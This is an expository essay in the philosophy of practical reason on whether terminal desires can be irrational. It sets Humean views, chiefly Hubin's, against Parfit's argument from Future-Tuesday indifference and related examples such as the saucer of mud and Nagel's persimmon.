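# Whether a terminal desire can be irrational

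## What a terminal desire is, and what it would mean to criticize one

People want many things only as a means to something else. A traveller wants a train ticket in order to travel, and someone can talk her out of wanting it by telling her that the trains are on strike. A terminal desire is a desire for something for its own sake, such as being free of pain, seeing a child do well, or hearing a piece of music again. Philosophers have long asked whether argument can show anything wrong with such a desire. The question belongs to the philosophy of practical reason, which studies how people should decide what to do and what to want.

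A terminal desire is a desire for something for its own sake. Humeans, who follow the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, think that no terminal desire is in itself irrational, whatever its object. Rationalists hold that some terminal desires are irrational because of their object or their pattern, whatever else the person wants. Their standard example comes from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday.

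The answer affects how we evaluate actions. Donald Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, observes that on the received view, if there is one, whether an action is rational depends on what the agent wants. But if the desire behind an action is irrational, it is hard to see how satisfying it could make the action rational. Hubin therefore asks whether a terminal desire can be "rationally impotent", meaning that someone can have the desire but no reason at all to act on it. The question also bears on how a reflective agent should regard a goal it acquired by accident, and on Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be.

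### Wanting a drink and wanting to turn on the faucet

A terminal desire is a desire for something for its own sake, with no further desire behind it. Hubin gives the example of a thirsty person who wants a drink of water and wants to turn on a drinking faucet. Her desire for the drink is normally terminal. Her desire to turn on the faucet is instrumental, because she has it only as a result of wanting the drink and believing that the faucet is an acceptable way to get one. Hubin calls terminal desires basic, Parfit calls them intrinsic, and Bostrom writes of final goals.

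Instrumental desires often form chains. Derek Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, describes someone who wants medical treatment to restore his health, wants health so that he can finish a great work of art, and wants to finish it so that he will be famous after his death. If he wants fame for its own sake, the chain ends there. Parfit rejects the common idea that every chain ends in a desire for pleasure or to avoid pain. People can even want pleasure as a means. Parfit imagines a power-hungry businessman who lies in the sun to enjoy himself, but only because his doctor has warned him that without relaxation his health will fail and his pursuit of wealth and power will suffer.

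A person can also want the same thing both terminally and instrumentally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. It is simplest to count these as two desires with the same object. The same entry describes cases where one desire supports another non-causally. Someone who wants to be civil may for that reason want not to shout at a drunk under her window. Keeping quiet is itself civil behavior, not a way to bring about civility later. Her wish to keep quiet is still not terminal, because her desire to be civil supports it.

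Hubin argues that whether a desire is terminal or instrumental depends on how it is currently related to the person's other desires and beliefs, not on its causes or history. He imagines a woman so conditioned to associate turning on faucets with the pleasure of a cool drink that she now has a basic desire to turn on faucets. Her liking for cool drinks helps explain how she came to have this desire, but she now wants to turn on faucets for its own sake.

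Hubin gives no further details about the case, such as whether the woman knows about her conditioning, whether the desire bothers her, or whether she has any mistaken belief about faucets. He uses the case only to fix a definition, but it is also a good test for almost every view about terminal desires, because the desire is harmless, its history is clear, and few people would see any point in what she wants.

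The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2009) separates cause from support in another way. Suppose you want a piece of fruit for its own sake, but some brute psychological mechanism would make you stop wanting it if it failed to taste good. Your expectation that it will taste good sustains the desire, but the good taste is not part of what you want, because getting the fruit satisfies the desire even if the fruit is tasteless. A desire can therefore depend on a belief only causally and still be terminal.

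According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some terminal desires may be innate, such as the desires for pleasure and for gentle touch, but many clearly are not. Its example is a fan who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win. Had he grown up in another city, he would probably support another team. His desire is an accidental value, a terminal desire that he has because of chance, habit or training rather than any merit he saw in its object. A leftover desire is an accidental value that began as an instrumental desire and persists after the purpose it served has gone. The woman's desire to turn on faucets is the model. Turning them on used to get her a drink, but the desire no longer depends on her thirst, so quenching her thirst gives her no reason to drop it.

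Calling a desire accidental or leftover does not by itself criticize it. Parfit thinks that many terminal desires are irrational, but he denies that a desire's origin settles whether it is. He argues that if hypnosis or brain surgery had given a man an irrational desire, this history would not show that the man was irrational. The man would be more open to that criticism if he had arrived at the same desire by calmly reflecting on the facts.

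### Three ways to criticize a desire

Sometimes the problem with a desire is the bad belief it rests on. Hubin's example is a man who wants to wear a garlic necklace because he irrationally believes in vampires. Philosophers disagree about where the fault lies in such cases. Parfit considers someone who wants to smoke because he thinks smoking will protect his health, and who thinks this because his neighbor smoked until the age of 100. The belief is irrational, but the desire makes perfect sense given the belief, and Parfit says that the smoker responds badly to his reasons for believing and well to his reasons for desiring. On either account, the criticism depends on a belief. It doesn't obviously apply to the woman at the faucet, unless someone can show that a desire like hers still contains a mistaken belief about the value of turning on faucets.

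A terminal desire can also be criticized for getting in the way of other things the person wants. Hubin mentions the desire to watch the late show every night, which may keep someone from things that matter more to her. If the woman's habit made her miss her bus every morning, she would have reason to get rid of the desire. Hubin's "Neo-Humean" is a modern follower of Hume who accepts that actions can be irrational even when no belief is at fault. The Neo-Humean would call such a desire irrational in this instrumental sense, but would add that the desire still counts in favor of acting on it for as long as she has it.

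Parfit distinguishes two kinds of reasons for or against a desire. Object-given reasons come from facts about the desire's object, and state-given reasons come from facts about having the desire. The two can conflict. If you knew that you would be tortured tomorrow, it might be better for you to want to be tortured, since you would then look forward to the day. That gives you a reason to bring about the desire if you can, but Parfit argues that it does not make torture worth wanting.

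The criticism in dispute is that a terminal desire is wrong in itself. The complaint is that this is not something to want for its own sake, or not a reasonable pattern of caring, rather than that the desire rests on a false belief or has bad effects. Hubin calls a desire noninstrumentally irrational if the criticism of it does not depend on the effects of having it. Some of these desires are also intrinsically irrational, meaning that their fault depends on nothing outside the desire, not even a contingent fact about the person who has it. A terminal desire that was irrational only because it clashed with its owner's beliefs would be noninstrumentally but not intrinsically irrational. Hubin sets aside desires that are logically impossible to satisfy, such as wanting something both to happen and not to happen, because nobody in the debate bases an argument on them.

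Humeans can still find fault with a set of desires taken together. The Brains Blog's *Rational Powers in Action I* (2021) illustrates this with decision theory, the formal theory of choice, which starts from an agent's preferences. On this approach, a single preference for pushpin, a simple game, over poetry is neither rational nor irrational, but it can belong to an incoherent set, such as preferring pushpin to poetry, poetry to chess, and chess to pushpin.

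### Irrational, as against immoral, odd, unintelligent or harmful

Hubin opens his paper with the line "Desires can be crazy, but can they be irrational?" Much of the difficulty is in distinguishing the charge of irrationality from similar criticisms.

A cruel desire is immoral, but it may not be irrational, because morality and rationality may set different standards. A Humean can condemn a cruel man as harshly as anyone without claiming that he reasons badly. Hubin points out that arbitrariness is always relative to a point of view. Whether a pain is mine or yours may be morally arbitrary, in that morality gives me no reason to prefer that you suffer it, but it is not arbitrary from the standpoint of my own interests.

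A terminal desire might also be criticized for being odd. Elizabeth Anscombe's example, which Richard Norman took over, is someone who wants a saucer of mud for its own sake. Norman held that such a desire is unintelligible and cannot provide an ultimate reason for acting. Hubin grants that in one ordinary sense we do not understand this person, because we cannot see what role the mud plays in her life. But he replies that our failure to sympathize with a desire does not show that the person who has it has no reason to satisfy it. If the complaint is instead that she can give no further reason for her desire, then it applies to every terminal desire, including the desire to avoid pain. This seems right, but a rationalist can still say that pain is worth avoiding because of what it is like, and that nothing comparable is true of mud.

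Calling a desire irrational is also different from calling the person who has it unintelligent. Someone could be very good at working out the consequences of actions and use that skill only to pursue a pointless end. Calling a desire harmful is a separate criticism too. Harm to others is a moral matter. Harm to the person who has the desire either sets back her other aims, which Humeans count as a reason against the desire, or gives her a reason against it whether or not she cares about the harm, which they deny.

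Hubin also suggests that even if some things are worth wanting and others are not, a desire for something not worth wanting might be better called "mistaken" than "irrational", just as a belief can be false even though the evidence made it reasonable to hold. Parfit similarly holds that facts provide reasons, while rationality depends on what we believe. A hotel guest who wrongly thinks the building is on fire may act rationally in jumping from it into a canal, although he has no reason to jump. But a man who knows all the relevant facts does not have this excuse, and Parfit thinks he can still want something irrationally.

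Some of the remaining disagreement is about how to use the word "irrational". Parfit reserves it for what deserves the strongest kinds of rational criticism, and compares it with "wicked", which is also an extreme term. T. M. Scanlon reserves it for people who fail by their own standards, for instance by not wanting what they judge they have reason to want. Parfit says that they do not really differ here, since Scanlon allows that desires can be open to serious rational criticism on other grounds.

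### Procedural and substantive rationality

Procedural rationality is reasoning well from the beliefs and desires one has. It covers consistency, attention to evidence, and fitting means to ends. Hubin describes a bettor who wants only to maximize his winnings and knows that the events he bets on are independent, yet bets as if they were linked. He fails procedurally because he does not act in a way that fits what he believes and wants, though neither the belief nor the desire is itself at fault.

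Substantive rationality is responding correctly to what there is reason to want, believe or do. The woman at the faucet might be procedurally faultless. She could know where the faucets are, spend no more time on them than she can spare, and have consistent preferences. If something is still wrong with her, it is that she wants something for its own sake that isn't worth wanting that way, which would be a substantive failing.

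Philosophers disagree about how to spell out substantive rationality. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, think that an account based on responding to reasons does best if it ties those reasons to the agent's evidence, though they argue that this is hard to make precise. John Broome, in *Reasons and rationality*, rejects the idea that rationality consists in responding correctly to reasons, or even to one's beliefs about reasons. He keeps a narrower requirement, which he calls enkrasia: if you believe that you ought to do something, rationality requires you to intend to do it. On his view, there could be reasons against wanting to turn on faucets, and the woman could miss them without being irrational, a possibility that the debate between Humeans and rationalists can hide.

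### Deserving criticism and giving a desire up

Whether an agent would lose a terminal desire after reflecting on it is partly a matter of psychology, and is a separate question from whether the desire deserves criticism. The woman might think about her conditioning and find that she no longer cares about faucets. That alone would not show that anything had been wrong with the desire, since people also lose desires through boredom or squeamishness. She might also come to agree that the desire is pointless and still want to turn on faucets.

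Philosophers also disagree about how reasoning changes desires. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, argues that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. If he is right, the woman could not reason her way out of her desire just by judging it pointless. She would also need another desire, such as a wish not to waste her time. Michael Smith, by contrast, has proposed that believing you would want something if you were rational tends to produce a terminal desire for it. Neither claim alone settles whether the woman deserves criticism.

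Richard Brandt, as quoted in Murphy (1999), held that a desire is irrational if it cannot survive clear and repeated judgments about established facts. Coherence theorists judge a desire by how well it fits with the person's other desires and values. Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach it by sound deliberation from her motivational set, his term for her desires, commitments, loyalties and dispositions to evaluate. His opponents believe in external reasons, which would apply to her even if no such deliberation could lead her to them.

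## The Humean view: no terminal desire is contrary to reason

Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a short section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reason and passion cannot compete for control of our actions. He was attacking the common view in moral philosophy that they do compete, and that reason wins in virtuous people. He used "passion" for both desires and emotions, so if his argument works, no terminal desire is open to rational criticism.

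### Hume's argument

Hume argued that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act, whether it establishes relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts with another person because he wants to pay what he owes, and without some such desire the total wouldn't matter to him. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another doesn't move us if we care about neither. Hume inferred that reason alone can't prevent an action either, because only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion. He therefore called reason "the slave of the passions".

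A rationalist could accept all of this and still criticize some desires. Reason might be powerless to remove a desire that is nonetheless irrational. Hume's next argument is therefore the one that matters most here:

1. A passion is an "original existence". It is not a copy of anything and does not represent anything. An angry man is simply in a certain state, as he is when he is thirsty, or sick, or more than five feet tall.
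2. To be contrary to truth or reason is to be an idea that fails to match the thing it represents.
3. So a passion cannot be contrary to truth or reason.

His best-known examples follow from this. He wrote that someone who prefers "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" is not going against reason. Nor is it contrary to reason to choose one's total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer what one admits is one's lesser good. Hume's claim was only that someone with these preferences need not be mistaken about anything; he was not recommending them.

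The comparison with height goes too far, since thirst is a desire for a drink and height is not a desire. But the argument requires only the weaker premise that wanting something is different from taking it to be the case. If a drought continues, a farmer who believes it has ended is mistaken, but a farmer who wants it to end is not. Philosophers who think that desiring something is partly seeing it as good would reject even this premise, because on their view a desire includes a representation that could be wrong.

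Hume allowed two ways of calling a passion unreasonable. Someone may have it because he wrongly supposes that something exists, or he may choose inadequate means to his end because he is wrong about causes and effects. Hume added that even in these cases the judgment, strictly speaking, is unreasonable, not the passion. If someone wants a piece of fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, his longing stops once you convince him that it won't. Hubin adds the correction that a false belief is not enough to make a desire irrational even in this derivative sense, because the belief may have been reasonable. The belief itself has to be irrational, as it would be if someone avoided a precipice because he thought the edge was likely to turn to whipped cream. Hubin also points out that these criticisms can apply only to desires that depend on other desires and beliefs, and so never to terminal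 desires.

Hume thought that people often feel their reason opposing their desires because some desires are calm. Benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children can direct what we do while producing very little feeling, so we mistake them for reason. When a mother controls her resentment for the sake of her children, a calm passion has overcome a violent one. A Humean could similarly say that the man who would sacrifice the world for his finger shocks us because we care steadily about other people's lives, and that we mistake this shock for the discovery of an error in his thinking.

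### Parfit's objection and Hubin's concession

The weak point is the second premise, which makes misrepresentation the only way to be contrary to reason. Derek Parfit objected in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage Hubin quotes, that reasoning is not concerned only with beliefs. There are also reasons for acting, and rationality is practical as well as theoretical. Actions don't represent anything either, yet we call some of them irrational. Hubin thinks that merely stating Hume's assumption comes close to refuting his argument.

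Hubin considers a reply on Hume's behalf. Hume could say that he has reduced practical rationality to theoretical rationality rather than ignored it, so that an action is irrational only when the agent has irrational expectations about its effects. The reduction fails for Hubin's bettor, who ignores what he knows about the odds when he bets but has no irrational belief. Hume might say that the bettor has chosen inadequate means, one of the two faults he allowed. But Hume said that in committing that fault we also deceive ourselves about causes and effects, and the bettor has not deceived himself. Hubin concludes that something can be contrary to reason without representing anything. He notes that the example is more controversial than it looks, since philosophers who define beliefs and desires by the behavior they produce often deny that anyone could be in the bettor's position.

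The concession defeats Hume's argument but doesn't show that his conclusion is false. The bettor goes wrong in how he pursues his end, and nothing in the example suggests that the end itself could be irrational. A Humean can still say that we can criticize actions only as means to what the agent wants, and desires only for their effects.

Some rationalists think that the concession weakens the Humean position much further. *Against All Reason?*, by Finlay, finds the following argument in Thomas Nagel, Jean Hampton and Christine Korsgaard. The principle that people ought to take the means to their ends applies to them whatever they want, so its authority can't come from any particular desire. Someone who accepts this one command of reason then has no principled ground for doubting that there are others. Finlay responds by siding with the historical Hume, who rejected practical irrationality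 altogether. He argues that every version of the means-end principle is either impossible to violate or unreasonable to demand. Suppose that someone values world peace and believes that only slaughtering half the world's population would achieve it. It would be unreasonable to require that she either pursue the slaughter or stop valuing peace.

Hubin's bettor depends on some version of the principle that Finlay rejects, so Hubin can't reject it as Finlay does. He can reply that a rule for fitting actions to ends does not evaluate the ends, and that accepting one rule of practical reason doesn't commit anyone to a second. This seems right, but Hubin has given up Hume's argument that no rule about ends is possible. Michael Smith's *Reason and Desire* describes a more modest approach, in which a Humean lists the rational criticisms that people can make of desires and hopes the list is complete.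 A Humean who takes this approach has to consider each proposed addition as it comes up.

### What Hubin keeps

Hubin's Neo-Humean judges terminal desires by their effects, and thinks that even one worth getting rid of, like the desire to watch the late show, gives a reason to act while it lasts. Effects can also count in a desire's favor. John Stuart Mill observed that people who aim only at their own happiness tend not to find it. If he is right, someone whose overriding desire is to be happy ought to develop other interests. In that sense reason requires her to have desires she lacks, but only because she already wants to be happy.

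The Neo-Humean can also tell people that they are wrong about what to do. Hubin imagines a friend who wants only to make money in the stock market and plans to invest in Megamotors. If he knows the stock is about to crash, he should tell her to put her money elsewhere, even though buying it makes sense given what she believes. Such advice corrects her beliefs without questioning her ends.

*Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (MacIntosh 2001) develops the idea that we can evaluate ends by the results of having them. One of its examples is a man who wants to be attractive to women, but whose desire makes him unattractive. By the standard of the desire itself, he should lose it. MacIntosh adds that a value can justify only while someone holds it. Once the man stops wanting to be attractive, his old desire no longer gives him a reason for anything. Most desires are not self-defeating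 like this. *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination* (Shemmer) argues that on a central version of the Humean view, any desire that gives reasons also gives reasons for keeping it. If that is correct, the woman who wants to turn on faucets for its own sake has some reason to go on wanting to, even if her other desires give her a stronger reason to stop.

Hubin denies that a terminal desire can be "rationally impotent", but he leaves open whether one can be "rationally enfeebled", giving a weaker reason than the desire's strength would suggest. A critic could therefore say, without contradicting him, that the desire to turn on faucets counts for very little because there is so little point in it. He also concedes that fleeting desires may give us no reasons at all if none of our real values support them, a point that will matter for Nagel's persimmon example. He suggests that "intrinsic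 valuing" might be a better term than "desire" for what he has in mind.

### The saucer of mud and the blades of grass

Richard Norman thought that a desire for a saucer of mud is unintelligible, and gives no reason to act, until the person who has it says what is desirable about the mud. She might enjoy the smell, for example, or like the feeling of possessing something. Norman went further and concluded that if such a description supplies the reason, the fact that she wants the mud adds nothing, and we can leave it out of the account.

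Hubin calls the woman Scarlet and separates several complaints that "unintelligible" might express. One is that we don't know exactly what she wants. If she thinks a saucer of mud confers honor on its owner, she wants to own one, but if she thinks it protects her from poltergeists, she may only want to hold it. We could find out by asking what the mud is for, but she could also just tell us that she wants to have this saucer with her always. Another complaint is that we don't know how she came to have such a strange desire. But we can understand a desire without knowing what caused it, just as we can a belief.

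We also can't sympathize with Scarlet, though we could if she told us that the mud came from Tara, her family's land, and reminded her of home. For Hubin, as before, our lack of sympathy doesn't show that she has no reason to hold the mud. Sympathy also varies with the observer. Another person who wanted a saucer of mud might sympathize with her, and it would be strange if the rationality of her desire depended on who was observing her.

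Hubin points out that no terminal desire rests on a further reason, but this does not fully answer Norman's stronger conclusion. Norman already allows for desires that need no further reason, provided the description of the thing wanted shows why it is desirable, as "being free of pain" plausibly does. Hubin would say pain seems different only because nearly everyone naturally dislikes it. They therefore disagree about whether the awfulness of pain gives us a reason to avoid it or only explains why we all want to.

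Chang defends a "hybrid" position between them in *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, arguing against Joseph Raz, T. M. Scanlon and Parfit, who trace reasons to what is valuable about an action or its results. Chang thinks desires can provide reasons too. Someone who agrees with Norman about pain could therefore still think that Scarlet's desire gives her a reason to hold the mud.

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. He differs from Scarlet, with whom he is often grouped, because he enjoys counting. A rationalist can agree that he has a reason to count, since enjoyment is worth having. To test the Humean view, we have to imagine a man who wants to count the blades but gets nothing out of it, not even relief when he finishes. Hubin's view implies that this man still has a reason to count. Many people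 will find this harder to accept than the original case, and their doubts can't come only from a failure to sympathize with someone else's pleasures.

A Humean might question whether the altered case still describes a desire. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, proposes that something matters to a person if she would be pleased by a full and vivid thought of it. On this account, a man who isn't pleased by the thought of counting grass has only an urge to count, and doesn't care about it in the way that gives people reasons. If the thought does please him, he is less strange than he seemed. Fehige observes that how plausible it is to exempt ends from rational criticism depends on how much we require of something before we call it an end. His account makes the Humean view easier to believe by excluding some of the most troubling cases, but it still allows for a man who is pleased by the thought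 of counting grass and gets no pleasure from doing it.

Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, has another explanation of why it can sound absurd to say that a desire gives someone a reason. A thirsty hiker in the desert wants a glass of ale, and the Devil offers him one in exchange for his child's soul. It seems wrong to say that the hiker has any reason to accept. Hubin suggests that he does have one, but that his reasons for refusing are so much weightier that mentioning it would be misleading. He calls this the defense from "swamped" reasons. It also works for anyone who wants a saucer of mud but has many more important things to do, though not for someone with no competing desires. If a man cared about nothing except his finger, nothing would swamp his reason to let the world be destroyed, and the Humean would have to accept that reason at full strength.

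### Nagel's persimmon

Wanting to eat a persimmon is easy to understand, but in Thomas Nagel's example the timing of the desire looks wrong. In *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon*, Maslen (2002) reports the example of someone who has a short-lived desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow, and who will have lost interest by then. If present desires give reasons, she has a reason to buy one today for a later self who won't want it. Nagel regarded this as a clear case of irrationality. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he gave a similar example of a person who suddenly wants to become a policeman on his thirty-fifth birthday, but doesn't expect the desire to last or expect to have any other reason to join the police then. Nagel thought that he should treat the desire as a nervous symptom and get rid of it.

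Nagel argued that Humeans need present desires about the future to give reasons, because they use such desires to explain prudence. On their view, a young woman has a reason to save for retirement only if she now wants something that saving will help to bring about, such as being comfortable when she is old. If Humeans respond to the persimmon example by denying that present desires about the future give reasons, they seem to lose her reason to save as well.

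Maslen replies that Humeanism, correctly understood, can account for prudent conduct and other conduct that comes from present desires about the future. Maslen defines Humeanism as the view that a person has a reason for an action if and only if the action fulfills, or is a means to fulfilling, one of her current desires. On that definition, the buyer of the persimmon does have a reason. A Humean can make this easier to accept by pointing out that she probably also wants to avoid wasting money and wants tomorrow to go well, and that these desires will usually outweigh a passing wish for fruit.

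MacIntosh defends the Humean view against Nagel by arguing that a rational person's present and future desires can't conflict in the ways that would cause trouble. His argument concerns agents whose preferences are well-ordered, meaning complete and consistent enough to guide every choice. Such an agent should keep a preference whenever doing so makes it more likely to be satisfied. If she keeps wanting the persimmon until tomorrow, she is more likely to eat it, so a fully rational agent would still want it tomorrow and the conflict would not arise. This is hard to accept, because it implies that a person who stops liking persimmons overnight is less than fully rational, when most of us would say that her tastes had changed.

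Hubin's remark about fleeting desires suggests a simpler reply. If only the things we really value give us reasons, a brief wish for a persimmon may give none, while a settled concern for one's old age does. This would distinguish the two cases as Nagel wants without appealing to reasons independent of the agent's attitudes. But a Humean who accepts it concedes that wanting something for its own sake is not always enough for a reason, and then has to say how deep or lasting a desire must be. A person who had valued saucers of mud all her life would also still have a reason to pursue them.

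### Who has to produce a theory

Hubin admits he has not proved his conclusion. He has examined Norman's argument from intelligibility, Richard Brandt's test of whether a desire would survive vivid awareness of the facts, and Parfit's charge that some patterns of concern are arbitrary, and he thinks they all fail, but another argument might succeed. He still thinks it reasonable to accept the Neo-Humean view, because critics carry what he calls a "burden of introduction". Since the view is plausible from the start, they must put forward a theory on which terminal desires can be irrational in themselves. Once they do, he thinks we should judge the theories on their merits, with no presumption in favor of either side.

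By 1999 Hubin went further, saying that the burden of proof probably lies with anti-Humeans. Some form of Humeanism seems to underlie the theories of rationality that social scientists and decision theorists use, and most anti-Humeans admit that a person's desires typically give her reasons, even if they think there are other reasons too. But Hubin thinks the real attraction of the view is that it connects reasons with motivation, because the desires that give us reasons also move us to act. Korsgaard had pointed out that any theory can say that people will act on their reasons insofar as they are rational. Hubin replies that everyone should accept that a reason for an end is also a reason for the means to it. He argues that even if all sides accept this principle, the Humean can still claim a connection with motivation that rival theories can't.

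The burden of introduction is fair but easy to meet. A rationalist can propose that the nature of agony gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it, and that a person who knows what agony is like and doesn't care about his own is irrational. This is already the kind of theory Hubin asks for, although it needs a good deal of explanation. Under Hubin's own rules, the Humean view has no further advantage once someone has proposed such a theory.

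The stronger claim about the burden of proof is less convincing. People do usually seem to have some reason to get what they want, but rationalists can explain this too, because most of what people want for its own sake, such as company, comfort, knowledge and the welfare of their children, is worth wanting. The two views agree about nearly all ordinary desires, so the success of Humean theories in economics or everyday planning gives little support to what those theories imply about Scarlet or the man with the scratched finger. In those unusual cases the Humean also makes a substantial claim, that wanting anything for its own sake gives a person a reason to pursue it. Many people doubt this when they think about the person who joylessly counts blades of grass, and a Humean needs an argument to answer them.

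## The rationalist view: Parfit's argument from Future-Tuesday indifference

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit had already sketched the kind of theory Hubin asks his critics for. He describes three versions of the view that what we have most reason to do depends on what we want at the time. On the Instrumental version, we should do whatever would best fulfill our present desires. On the Deliberative version, we should do what we would want if we knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences. Parfit defends the Critical version, which adds that some desires are irrational in themselves and give us no good reason to act, and that rationality may require us to have others. He uses "irrational" broadly, for anything open to rational criticism, so desires can be more or less irrational and can give weaker or stronger reasons.

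### The man who ignores Tuesdays

Parfit thinks that strange tastes, such as enjoying a food that disgusts everyone else, are not open to rational criticism. He loves cold showers, while other people hate them, and he thinks neither attitude is irrational. He takes the same view of the many people who can't bear the sound of squeaking chalk but don't mind very similar squeaks. The charge of irrationality is more plausible when someone has to undergo one of two ordeals and prefers the one he knows will hurt more. Even then, the person may have an explanation. He may want to do penance, toughen himself for later pains, or strengthen his will, or he may believe that greater suffering brings wisdom.

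Parfit's main example rules out all such explanations. He imagines a man who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences, and cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on future Tuesdays. When a Tuesday arrives, he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him. But when choosing in advance, he will book a very painful operation for next Tuesday rather than a much less painful one for next Wednesday.

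No false belief explains the man's choice. He knows that the operation will hurt much more on Tuesday, and he agrees that he will be the one who suffers. He also knows that Tuesday is only a calendar convention. If he thought that someone else occupied his body on Tuesdays, or that some god made Tuesday suffering unreal, a Humean could trace the fault to that belief. Parfit stipulates that he has no such belief and is simply indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays.

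His preferences at any one time are also consistent. Suppose he compares possible futures by adding up the intensity of the pains in each, leaving out any that fall on a future Tuesday. A pain of intensity 1 on Wednesday counts as 1, and a pain of intensity 10 on Tuesday counts as 0, so he prefers the pain on Tuesday. This method ranks every possible future and never produces a cycle like the one with pushpin, poetry and chess. His preferences might still conflict over time. Sharon Street, who defends the man, distinguishes two readings of the example, and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that on one of them his earlier and later selves are effectively at war.

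We can set out the argument like this:

1. If only false belief or inconsistency can make a pattern of concern irrational, this man is not irrational.
2. He is irrational.
3. So something else can make a pattern of concern irrational.

The argument is valid, and the stipulations are meant to ensure that the first premise is true. A defender of the Deliberative version might reply that nobody thinking clearly would have such a preference. Parfit answers that if this is true by definition, the defender must already have decided which desires are irrational in order to define "thinking clearly". If it is a prediction about what clear thinkers would prefer, it could be false. He thinks that even if the prediction were true, a complete theory of rationality should imply that the preference is irrational, rather than rely on nobody having it.

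### Drawing an arbitrary line

Many readers will accept the second premise as soon as they hear the example, but Parfit also explains what he thinks is wrong with the man. If we ask him why he prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday, he can only answer that the agony will be on a Tuesday. "This is no reason," Parfit writes. The man cares less about some pains than about others that are just as bad. He draws this arbitrary line using a difference that Parfit calls "purely positional", which has nothing to do with what the pains are like.

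One objection is that the example is too bizarre for us to learn anything from it. Parfit responds by comparing it with patterns of concern that are closer to ordinary. Many people care more about pains in the near future than about more distant ones, and whether this is irrational is disputed. Parfit imagines a man with a cruder bias, who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain starting in 13 months over two weeks starting in 11 months, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. Parfit finds it hard to believe that a pain could deserve half as much concern because it will come after 53 weeks instead of 52.

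Parfit makes the same point about concern for other people. A man with what he calls Within-a-Mile Altruism cares greatly about everyone who lives less than a mile from his home, and very little about anyone farther away. He gives generously to victims of a fire or flood within the mile, but doesn't help victims a mile and a quarter away. This reflects how much he cares about their suffering, not a policy of limiting his giving. Such a policy might be sensible for someone who can't afford to give to everyone, since the limit has to go somewhere.

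Parfit concedes that someone with no concern for others may be deplorable without being irrational, and that it isn't irrational to care more about one's own community. So the Within-a-Mile Altruist could escape the charge of irrationality by ceasing to care about his neighbors too. This result is odd, but it makes sense if the fault lies in the line he draws. The criticism is then that if you care about the suffering of strangers, the fact that one of them lives slightly more than a mile away is no reason to care less about him.

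If the same were true of the man who ignores Tuesdays, he could escape criticism by ceasing to care about any of his future pain. Most of us would think this made him worse. He would still be distinguishing present from future pain, and one could call that line arbitrary too, but it seems more natural to say that he is ignoring something that matters. So the complaint about arbitrary lines doesn't fully explain why his attitude to Tuesdays seems so badly wrong.

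### Hubin's replies

Hubin points out that Parfit wanted to show that desires can be irrational, but gave examples of patterns of concern. Perhaps a pattern of concern is just a set of desires of various strengths. If so, the man's desire to avoid minor pain on other days is stronger than his desire to avoid unbearable pain on future Tuesdays. Even then, the example supports only part of the Critical theory, on which single desires can also be irrational. Hubin doesn't rely on this objection. He assumes that a Neo-Humean will want to defend patterns of concern too, since they seem to be "original existences" in Hume's sense as much as desires are.

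Hubin's main reply relies on his point that nothing is arbitrary except from some point of view. To show that the man is irrational, Parfit would have to show that the man's indifference is arbitrary from a point of view that rationality requires everyone to take, and Hubin thinks Parfit hasn't done this. Parfit might claim that the indifference is arbitrary from every point of view except the man's own, but Hubin answers that this wouldn't be enough, because there may be no point of view that rationality requires.

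The man can't give a reason for his pattern of concern, but Hubin answers, as he did about the saucer of mud, that nobody can give a further reason for a terminal desire. If the man said that future Tuesdays are special in some way that makes it sensible to ignore them, his indifference would depend on this belief and on a desire to ignore days that are special in that way, so it would not be terminal. Hubin challenges Parfit's supporters to find a sense of "reason" in which we can give reasons for our terminal desires but the man can't give any for his.

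Parfit also says that it is irrational to desire something that is in no respect worth desiring. Hubin calls this a "bald assertion". He accepts that some things may be desirable in themselves by moral, aesthetic, political, military or prudential standards. But for any set of desires, we can easily construct a standard that doesn't endorse it and, if the set is consistent, another that does. A critic therefore has to show that his standard is the one rationality requires. If he says that it isn't arbitrary, Hubin will ask from what point of view it isn't arbitrary.

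This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the word "arbitrary" settles the matter. But we could ask the same question about standards that Hubin accepts. Suppose someone ignores all the evidence he comes across on Tuesdays. We would call him irrational even if he rejected every standard we used to correct him. Hubin likewise thinks his bettor is irrational for betting against what he knows about the odds, whether or not the bettor cares about fitting means to ends. So a standard can apply to people who don't accept it, even if we can't defend it without relying on it. Hubin and Parfit disagree about whether any standard of this kind applies to what we want for its own sake.

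### The nature of pain as a reason

A rationalist can answer Hubin's challenge by appealing to what Parfit calls object-given reasons, since a reason for a desire needn't be another desire. If I read a book because it is witty, my reason is its wit, not my desire to read it. Similarly, what agony feels like gives a person a reason to want to avoid it, even if they want to avoid it for its own sake. The man who ignores Tuesdays can point only to the date, which doesn't affect how bad the operation will be.

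The two sides also disagree about what determines the strength of a reason. On most desire-based theories, the strength of a person's reason to get something depends on how strongly she wants it, while on the value-based theories that Parfit prefers, it depends on how worthwhile getting it would be. On the value-based view, then, the man's lack of concern doesn't weaken his reason to avoid the operation on Tuesday. Parfit thinks the deepest disagreement is about reasons for having desires, because desire-based theories can't recognize such reasons.

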